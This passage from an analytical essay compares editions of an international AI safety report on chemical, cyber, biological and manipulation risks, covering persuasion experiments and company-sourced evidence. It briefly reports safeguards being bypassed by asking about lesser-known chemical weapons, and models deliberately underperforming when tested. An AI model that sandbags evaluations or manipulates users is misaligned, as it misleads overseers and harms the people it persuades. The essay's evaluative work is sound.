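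A molecule in roughly the right position may also have the wrong form. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, warns that models of this type can produce mirror-image versions of a molecule or distort its bonds. Abramson and colleagues reported that they could usually avoid such errors by generating several predictions.

Neither point changes what the score means for chemical weapons. Knowing where a molecule sits on a protein can help a researcher understand how a drug or a poison works, but it doesn't establish how toxic the molecule is, how to make it or whether it would survive long enough to harm anyone. The test also had no human participants, so it could not measure uplift. The same is true of the drug-design study, and the synthesis tools' ability to suggest a route doesn't measure uplift either. Measuring it would require trials with novices in chemistry, like those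 in biology.

### The UK's chemistry tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to separating chemistry from biology. Its trends report came too late for the 2026 Report, since the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) is dated 18 December. AISI wrote separate sets of more than 280 open-ended questions for chemistry and biology and gave them to AI models and to specialists, most with PhDs. By 2025 the best models were well ahead of the biologists, while their performance in chemistry was "quickly catching up".

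The institute's summary puts the models' lead in chemistry and biology at up to 60%, but the 60% figure is for biology. Part of the gap between the subjects may come from measuring the lead as a percentage of the specialists' score. The specialists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a large percentage lead is harder to achieve in chemistry. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% ahead of the biologists but only 27% ahead of the chemists.

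Other results in the summary also come mainly from biology. The best models beat experts by almost 90% at solving problems in laboratory experiments. AISI gives the expert score for this comparison as 44%, which matches its figure for biology; its figure for chemistry is 38%. AISI also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. This measures uplift in planning, but the task was to recover a virus. A heading that covers both subjects can easily make the chemical evidence look stronger than it is, though none of these results shows that AI would fail to help with chemistry.

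### Differences in scale, skill and likelihood

An attacker using a chemical weapon has to make enough of it and deliver it to the victims, whereas a small amount of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic. This limits the scale of most chemical attacks and makes large-scale production a more important barrier than it is for contagious pathogens. Help with planning a synthesis would do little to overcome that barrier.

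But chemical attacks may be more likely. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, after its attempts to use biological weapons failed. This is only one case, and the cult had money and trained scientists, but it suggests that biological weapons, which could do more harm than chemical ones, may also be harder to use.

When the two risks differ in this way, a combined assessment can mislead. Suppose a country has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a chemical attack that kills 50 people, and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a biological attack that kills a million.

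| Invented case | Chance of either attack in a year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | About 5% | 22.5 |
| AI doubles only the chemical risk | About 10% | 25 |
| AI doubles only the biological risk | About 5% | 42.5 |

Doubling the chemical risk makes an attack about twice as likely but adds only 11% to expected deaths, while doubling the biological risk adds 89% but barely changes the chance of an attack. A report could describe either change as an increase in "biological and chemical risk", but a government would need to prepare for them differently.

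The pairing may also hide a difference in how well companies protect their models against biological and chemical misuse. AISI took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get past. AISI did not publish a separate figure for chemical weapons, but the 2026 Report notes that researchers had bypassed some filters by asking about lesser-known chemical weapons.

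## Manipulation of opinion: persuasive in experiments, uncertain in effect

Unlike the risk from chemical weapons, manipulation has been studied in many trials with people. Well over 100,000 people took part in the experiments below, and AI usually changed some of their opinions. Researchers know much less about how often this happens outside experiments, or whether it has larger effects, such as changing the result of an election. The Safety Report's assessment of manipulation therefore changed less between 2024 and 2026 than its assessments of cyber and biological risk, even though the experiments became much bigger.

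### How the subject changed

The Interim Report covered "disinformation and manipulation of public opinion", and defined disinformation as false information that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. A fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe would fit that definition, while a true story told selectively to inflame voters might manipulate them without being disinformation.

In January 2025 the heading became "Manipulation of public opinion". It was broader than the section, which was still mostly about fake text, images and video. But the section added a kind of influence that needs no false claims, in which AI agents exploit a user's emotional dependence, feed their anger or threaten to expose their secrets.

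The 2026 heading, "Influence and manipulation", no longer mentions the public. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two. The target can now be a single person, such as a lonely user of a companion app or a shopper talking to an AI sales agent. The section also discusses unintended effects, although it appears under malicious use. Most of the material on watermarks and detection tools now appears only under fake content.

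These changes make the editions harder to compare. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence that AI can produce manipulative content has increased since January 2025, but some of that evidence concerns flattery and impersonation, which the earlier manipulation sections hardly covered. The definition also fits the experiments poorly, because most of them measure whether people changed their minds, which happens in honest persuasion too.

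### From a message to its effect on society

A campaign to manipulate the public has to make content, get it in front of people, change what they believe and thereby affect society. A diagram of this chain in the 2025 Report shows strong evidence that AI can make the content, but increasingly sparse evidence about the later steps. Bengio attributed the sparse evidence to gaps in research and warned against taking it as proof that such campaigns fail.

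There is less evidence for each step because each is harder to study than the one before. Researchers can test whether a model's article is convincing by showing it to readers. They need data from social media companies to find out how many people saw such articles online. Measuring a change in belief requires a comparison group that did not see the message, and attributing an election result to that change requires separating the message's effect from that of everything else voters heard. The most realistic experiments would also be unethical because they would involve manipulating people without their consent.

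An invented example shows why the later steps matter. Suppose a foreign government wants to influence an election in a country with 10 million voters. Its posts reach 1% of them, or 100,000 people, and change the minds of 2% of those people, or 2,000. Half of the changes last until polling day, so the campaign gains 1,000 votes. If AI cuts the cost of writing the posts by 90% but no more people see them, the campaign still gains 1,000 votes. Doubling the posts' persuasiveness would gain it 2,000, and reaching ten times as many people would gain it 10,000.

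AI has made the clearest difference to the cost and quality of content. The 2025 Report cites research finding that language models can cut the cost of generating content by up to 70%. People also overestimate how well they can tell AI-written text from human writing. In one experiment, nearly 99% of participants failed at least once to identify an AI-written fake news story, though a single mistake is weak evidence that someone can't tell the difference.

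### The dispute over distribution

All three full-length editions include the argument that distributing fake content is harder than making it. If so, AI has removed an obstacle that was never very important. Research on "cheapfakes", crude edits made without advanced AI, supports this view by suggesting they may do as much harm as sophisticated deepfakes. Social media companies also limit the reach of suspected fakes with human moderators, labels and checks on sources.

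The opposing argument is that platforms' algorithms often favour engaging content over accurate content, so a campaign that can cheaply produce thousands of versions of a story has more chances that one of them will spread. On this view, the volume of content affects its distribution.

In a 2024 experiment, participants rated AI-made fake news as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people, but they shared both at about the same rate, roughly 12%. Doubting a story may therefore do little to stop readers from sharing it. However, the AI stories were shared no more often than the human ones, so AI would help a campaign mainly by producing more stories or producing them more cheaply.

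The 2025 Report cites a review of 99 studies on fake news, only eight of which tried to measure its direct effects. Those eight generally found that the spread and consumption of fake news were limited and concentrated in particular groups, which casts doubt on earlier claims that it had a wide influence on elections. But eight studies are few, and they looked at fake news in general. Fake news could also strongly affect the groups that see most of it, even if average exposure is low.

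Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of distribution in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two persuasion experiments with 10,417 people in total. In one, participants either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The other experiment compared a newer chatbot with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

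Chen and colleagues then recruited people to talk to a chatbot, both through advertisements on Meta's platforms and through the paid survey site Prolific. They combined the costs with the lasting 5-point effect and compared the result with unskippable YouTube advertisements.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per contact | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
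| Meta ads offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube ads | $0.05 | $100 |

Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would cost less per persuaded voter than the ads by assuming that it would be as effective in the real world as in the experiment, while the ads would have only 1% of their experimental effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they surveyed. At the median estimate of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

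The finding about scale does not depend on that assumption. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, and that Prolific's entire pool of American users would supply only 5,500 votes. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people use chatbots.

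### What the experiments found

In the debate study that the Interim Report cited, people exchanged opinions and rebuttals with either another person or an AI system, and the two were equally persuasive. The 2025 Report describes a debate study with a similar result, in which the AI was more persuasive when it had the kind of personal information people post on social media.

Another early study tested whether AI could change firmly held beliefs. GPT-4 tried to talk 2,190 people out of conspiracy theories in three-turn conversations. Their reported belief fell by 15–20%, and the reduction lasted for up to two months. The result does not show that the model could talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily, and Bengio and colleagues still listed this as an open question in 2026.

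The 2026 Report has a table of experiments that it presents as representative. The main results from six of them are below. The researchers measured change in different ways, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| What participants did | Participants | Change with AI | Change with human persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed a conspiracy theory | 2,190 | 16.5 points less belief | Not tested |
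| Read political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Read a message about a policy | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Discussed a political issue | 76,977 | 12 points | Not tested |
| Wrote about social media with biased AI suggestions | 1,506 | 13 points | Not tested |
| Discussed the answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |

In the experiments with written messages, AI and people were about equally persuasive. The propaganda study is the more realistic of these because its human-written text was real covert propaganda. AI had its clearest lead in the trivia conversations, but people may change their minds about a trivia answer more readily than about a political opinion.

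The experiment on biased writing suggestions fits the definition of manipulation better than most, because fewer than 30% of participants noticed the bias. A seventh experiment in the Report's table, which tested sabotage, also fits well. In it, 108 people worked on realistic tasks with documents of 40,000 words, and AI raised their error rate by 40 points. These results are closer to what the 2026 heading describes than a change of mind after an open argument, but they come from much smaller samples than the political experiments.

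### The largest experiment of 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 models and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

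Conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Many earlier studies used single messages, so they may have underestimated how persuasive a chatbot can be. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original change in opinion.

The 2026 Report's figure of 12 points is close to the result for the most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points. Bengio and colleagues also report that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Hackenburg and colleagues found this increase among models they had trained for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had trained with their own methods.

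How developers adapt a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open-weight model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a company's service or being subject to its safeguards.

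In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Other studies in the 2026 Report found that personal information added about 3 points, so the effect of tailoring messages to each voter, often a central fear about political manipulation, remains uncertain.

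Many of those facts were wrong. About 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, but for the March version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors did not seem to cause the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. People may be responding to the large number of apparently relevant claims, which they have little chance to check during a nine-minute conversation.

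Participants stayed for seven turns on average, though they could have stopped after two and still been paid, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. The most persuasive format may therefore also be the hardest to get people to use.

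### "Documented but not yet widespread"

The 2026 Report describes real-world AI manipulation as "documented", meaning that researchers and companies have found actual cases. People have used AI to try to change others' political opinions and to get money or sensitive information from them. Companies have also begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations and to use AI sales agents. The report counts these as influence but does not suggest that they are all harmful.

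The claim "not yet widespread" is weaker than it sounds, because the systematic evidence for it is limited. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little sign that people had widely shared the content. In Meta's review of the 2024 elections on its own platforms, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. That figure excludes AI-written posts that nobody flagged or recognised, and the experiments suggest that people often fail to recognise them.

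The 2026 Report gives a stronger impression in its cyber section, where a table includes influence operations for comparison. There the Report judges that AI is likely to have contributed to the sustained high level of these operations, because several sources describe groups using AI to expand them. Both passages can be right, since many groups may be using AI to produce propaganda that few people read.

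Bengio and colleagues also give reasons why persuasion may be harder outside a laboratory. Getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. Being wrong matters more in real life than in a survey, so people may be slower to change their minds. They may also hear competing views. These reasons are plausible but mostly theoretical. One real-world estimate the Report cites is that consumers' complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation when AI had written them. This case is unusual because the companies had a reason to read the complaints, so the writers didn't need to find an audience.

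The assessment of wider harm has hardly changed since 2024. The Interim Report noted that deepfakes had apparently appeared in several national elections, but there was little scientific evidence of their impact. It also warned that people might come to trust all information less. Politicians could then dismiss genuine evidence against them as AI-made, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend", even if no fake had changed anyone's vote. In 2025 Bengio added a more hopeful possibility, that people would adapt as they had to image-editing software. Both outcomes are hard to detect by measuring reactions to individual messages.

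Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Consistent with this, the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment was equally persuasive whether it described itself as an AI or pretended to be human.

### AI companions

The First Key Update gave a section to AI companions and none to manipulation, even though Hackenburg and colleagues had published their study of persuasion in July. The writers may have thought that another experiment showing persuasion did not change the overall assessment, whereas companion apps already had tens of millions of users and there were reports of serious harm.

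These reports included cases of self-harm, but Bengio and the writing team also mentioned potential benefits for people who are lonely or have depression. The 2026 Report brings companions into its section on manipulation and explains that training a model on users' feedback may reward it for manipulating them, because people tend to approve of answers that please them.

Companion apps matter to the argument about distribution because their users come back voluntarily. A campaign might pay more than $2 for a few minutes of a voter's attention, while a companion app may have its users' attention every day for months. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people grow to trust them, but their study tested only single conversations. Someone who depends on a companion for comfort also will not necessarily adopt its political views.

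### New evidence in 2026

The strongest new reason for concern is that chatbots now seem to outperform campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In the August experiment, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. Every model in the August experiment argued the side it was assigned.

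Better models may not be the only reason for the change since the 2025 study. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation in August, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments, and longer conversations may be more persuasive. The comparison on the minimum wage is also indirect, because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page and Chen, Kalla and Le instead adjusted a result from their earlier study. The November experiment used newer models but did not test advertisements. Both experiments measured opinions immediately after the conversation, when the effect is likely to be largest.

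The experiments also show that persuasiveness is hard to predict. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest effects and xAI's Grok the smallest. Telling GPT-4.1 to argue with information, the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, reduced its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A safety test of one model with one set of instructions could therefore miss how persuasive another combination would be.

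The 2026 Report compares AI's persuasiveness with that of non-experts in conversation, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is also more persuasive than experts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the research from opinions to behaviour. This weakens the objection that people in surveys merely adjust their answers, though a small action is much easier to prompt than a change of vote.

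Doubts about how much chatbots change opinion in practice are still mainly about reach. Campaign messages often have very little effect in the real world, so a chatbot doesn't have to be very persuasive to beat an advertisement. But millions of people see an advertisement without choosing to. A chatbot that is 50% more persuasive but reaches 1% as many people would change far fewer minds.

That advantage would shrink if voters themselves went to chatbots for political information. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week when the 2026 Report came out. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that someone who gained control of a system that voters trust could use it to persuade them on a large scale. That person would not have to pay for each conversation, so the cost estimates from 2025 would no longer apply. But they would have to gain control of a popular system and hide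 its bias from journalists, researchers and competitors.

Evidence from elections in 2026 is harder to interpret than the experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a July 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR on AI, voters and campaigns. Such accounts can show that campaigns use AI. To find out how many votes the AI changes, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters it contacts and compare them with the rest.

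## What kinds of evidence changed the assessments

The assessments of the four domains draw on tests of what models can do, studies of how much they help or influence people, cases of real misuse, developers' precautionary decisions and official forecasts. Reports of real misuse did the most to change the assessment of cyber risk. In biology, the change came from capability tests and the precautions developers took because of them. Studies with people are the most direct way to measure how much a model helps its users, but they contributed little to the change in biology.

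| Domain | Largest change | Evidence behind it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | From state-linked groups "exploring" AI (January 2025) to "strong evidence" that criminals and states use it (February 2026) | Observed misuse | Attackers use AI in real operations | Whether attacks have become more frequent or harmful |
| Biological | From no "clear current threat" (May 2024) to models that developers could not rule out as a help to novices (2025) | Capability tests, then precautionary decisions | Models no longer lack the relevant knowledge | Whether a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon |
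| Chemical | From no assessment (May 2024) to a section shared with biology (January 2025) | Capability tests, partly of design software | Software can propose toxic molecules | How much AI helps anyone make or use them |
| Manipulation | From a few persuasion experiments (May 2024) to many, some very large (February 2026) | Studies with people | AI can change the opinions people report in an experiment | How many opinions it changes elsewhere |

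Official forecasts caused none of these changes. The October 2025 update cites two official forecasts on cyber, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security, and none on biology. Both support a judgement that the writers could already have based on tests and misuse reports. The 2026 Report also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, but these cover how capable AI will become, not what criminals will do with it.

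Precautionary decisions are not fully independent evidence because they depend on the other kinds. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4 contains an uplift trial, test scores and the decision to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite it eight times in the 2026 section on biological and chemical risks, and again in the sections on cyber and manipulation. Treating the trial, the scores and the safeguards as three separate reasons for concern counts some of the same evidence more than once. The decision does add the judgement of people who had seen unpublished results and whose company would bear the cost of the safeguards. But Anthropic made that decision only because it had set a threshold in advance, and a company with no threshold could release an equally capable model without making a decision that could be cited as evidence.

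A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is also weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments.

### What researchers can test

Cyber is the easiest of the four domains to test. A researcher can let a model attack a copy of a network that is cut off from the internet. Nobody gets hurt, it is usually clear whether the attack worked, and the same test can be run on the next model. In their article for Transformer, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which the best models' success rate at reproducing known flaws in real software, given one attempt at each, rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. GPT-4.1 discovered seven confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 discovered 22. Other researchers can check such results by running the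 code.

The evidence still has gaps. In January 2025 Bengio called for tests on replicas of physical infrastructure, and noted that it was hard to tell how difficult the tasks given to models were without data on how long people take to do them. Outside testers have also got better results from some models than pre-release tests did, by giving the models better supporting software. A developer's own result may therefore be closer to the minimum a model can do than the maximum.

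A full test of whether AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon would involve making one, which international treaties prohibit. Even a partial test may break national security laws, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to argue that the results would also apply to weapons.

Secrecy makes that argument harder to check. Governments keep much of what they know about malicious actors confidential, including where their projects tend to get stuck, so outsiders can't be sure which step AI would have to make easier for the danger to grow. Developers also sometimes withhold their results or publish them with little detail. Bengio also found that studies define "novice" and "expert" differently. A novice may be any member of the public or someone with a degree in the subject, and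 an expert may have just finished a PhD or have decades of experience. Two trials could therefore both report uplift for novices but imply very different numbers of people who could become dangerous.

Waiting for attacks would not settle the question soon either. Suppose that AI doubles the chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of two years without an attack would fall only from about 98% to 96%, so the absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen constantly, which gives investigators many cases in which to look for AI.

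Experiments on persuasion are legal and fairly cheap, so they can have tens of thousands of participants, but the most important effects of manipulation happen outside them. Measuring those effects requires field studies that track what people see and what they later believe or do. Even a company that could read every conversation on its service would struggle to count cases of manipulation, because researchers disagree about what separates it from legitimate persuasion.

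How quickly evidence appears also matters, because the full report is annual. A hacking test can produce a score soon after a model comes out, while a trial with people can take months to run and publish. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came out just after the 2026 Report. Bengio and colleagues observe that earlier uplift studies quickly became outdated as models improved. The evidence that best measures a risk may therefore arrive too late to change an edition.

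### How much evidence comes from AI companies

To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio accepted no input from companies for the Interim Report. He still cited their research, so the report's evidence was not independent of them. He described companies as the main driver of recent advances in AI and as active contributors to research on its risks.

The reference lists partly show this dependence. In the October 2025 update, a star marks a source if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint (a paper released before peer review) and at least half its authors work at for-profit AI companies. The table counts each source once per section.

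| Section | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (with chemistry in January and February) | 10 of 70 starred (14%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 18 of 81 (22%) |
| Cyber | 9 of 29 (31%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 32 of 92 (35%) |
| Manipulation | 4 of 47 (9%) | No section | 17 of 109 (16%) |

In October 2025, the biology assessment seems to rely far more on evidence from companies than the cyber assessment does. Six of its nine starred sources are companies' documents about their own models, and the other three describe AI tools for research. Bengio and the writing team cite five sources for their statement that models could help people obtain pathogens, simplify procedures and fix laboratory errors, and all five are starred. The virology test is an important exception because its source has no star.

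The low figure for cyber is misleading because the three starred sources, reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the misuse of their products, provide most of the section's evidence about real attackers. The main other source of such evidence is Europol's assessment of criminal use. Most of the unstarred sources are about hacking tests, forecasts or defence. The same pattern appears in 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite five sources, all starred, for the statement that AI developers increasingly report attackers using their models. In their table comparing AI use with trends in attacks, 11 of the 14 sources are starred.

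Some company work also lacks a star. Two unstarred cyber sources in the October update, a post by Anthropic and one by Google, should have stars under the update's own definition. Including them would raise the count to five of 20. The rule about authors covers only preprints, so a journal article written mostly by company staff can have no star. The paper on AlphaFold 3, for example, has none in the 2025 Report, although Google DeepMind and its sister company built the model.

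The main worry about this dependence is that a company decides which cases to investigate, which to publish and how much to reveal, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts it closed. It may want to look vigilant or avoid embarrassing details. Even an honest company can create a false trend. Suppose 200 groups misuse a chatbot every year, and its developer catches 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second, after improving its monitoring. Known cases would rise from 20 to 60 with no increase in misuse.

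AI companies' misuse reports are useful because only the company can see what people do on its service. Police and security firms may find AI-written code after an attack, but they can rarely see the requests that produced it. A company also has little to gain from inventing cases in which criminals used its product, which is a good reason to believe the reported cases happened. The reports are strong evidence that attackers use AI, though they are weak evidence of how quickly that use is growing.

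Biology is different because outsiders can repeat some of the tests, but not all. Companies have internal models that are more capable than their public ones, and they may test a model without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several governments have begun to develop rules on transparency and incident reporting, which could eventually provide evidence beyond what companies choose to share. It is too early to know how well these rules will work.

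### Other explanations for the changes

New writers could make a risk appear to change by describing the same evidence differently. The 2026 Report lists 33 lead writers, chapter leads and other writers, 13 of whom were in the writing group for the 2025 Report. They include Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the test of o1's hacking ability, and Nicole Wheeler, a biosecurity researcher. The contributor lists do not show who wrote which section, but the team kept some of its specialists when the lead writers changed.

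Small differences in wording are still unreliable evidence that the assessed risk has changed. On the day the October update came out, Bengio and colleagues wrote in Transformer that advanced models "could now assist in developing biological weapons". The update's biology section reads "could soon assist". The two texts shared a Chair, lead writers and most of their evidence, so a shift from "soon" to "now" between two editions would not by itself show that the risk had grown.

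The larger changes rest on events outside the writing team's control, since it was companies that published the misuse reports and added the safeguards. Most of the evidence was also new. In the October update, 14 of the 16 biology sources and 16 of the 20 cyber sources are dated 2025, after the 2025 Report was finished. Exceptions include the 2024 Europol assessment, which was new to the series but which the 2025 Report could have cited.

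Misuse takes up more of the 2026 Report's risk chapter because the Report has a narrower scope, but that does not explain the new wording on attackers' use of AI or on safeguards. Much of that wording had already appeared in October.

A risk might also look larger simply because there is more research on it to report. Source counts are a rough check on this. Between the two full editions, the manipulation section went from 47 sources to 109, while the section on biology and chemistry went from 70 to 81. If the amount of research determined the assessments, the one for manipulation should have changed more than the one for biology, but it changed less. Cyber fits the explanation better, with a rise from 29 sources to 92. These counts include papers on safeguards and depend on how freely the writers cite, so they aren't conclusive, but they make it unlikely that the volume of research alone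 explains the change in the biology assessment.

The explanation is more convincing for chemical weapons. The Interim Report left them out for lack of research, and their inclusion in 2025 did not follow a major finding about chatbots and chemistry. The change reflects what the writers were able and willing to cover more than it reflects the danger.

Policymakers' attention is hard to separate from the evidence, but it probably affects which risks researchers and companies test more than it affects what the tests find. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that biological weapons had "taken centre stage" at AI safety summits. He wrote this before the safeguards of 2025, so attention alone cannot explain why the assessment of biological risk changed that year. It may help explain why companies had tests and thresholds ready for biology, and fewer for chemistry. Manipulation also had plenty of attention.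 A 2024 survey found that most Americans, across the political spectrum, were highly concerned about AI being used to create false information about election candidates, yet the assessment of manipulation barely changed.

### Disagreement on the record

Only the Interim Report has a page of "Differing views", and both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel. He found the general tone too negative and worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, along with possible regulation. He considered the omission of material on human rights assessments significant.

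Neither entry disputes the order of the domains or any finding about cyber, biological or chemical risk. The second is relevant to manipulation because it calls for more on effects across society, where the evidence was weakest. The series has since moved partly in the other direction, as the 2026 Report focuses more on individual users in its section on manipulation and leaves broader effects on human rights to other assessments.

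The contents pages of the two full editions list no page of differing views, but members may have settled their objections during drafting or chosen not to record them. The 2025 Report says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues write only that contributors "differ on some points". The United States had a panel member for the first two reports but is missing from the list of countries in the 2026 Report. That report gives no reason for the absence, which is not a recorded objection to any finding.

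Most of the disagreement still visible is in the risk sections, where the writers describe disputes among researchers. In the October update, Bengio and the writing team report "significant debate" about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers make biological weapons. Readers can learn from such passages that experts disagree, but not whether any panel members or writers were among the doubters.
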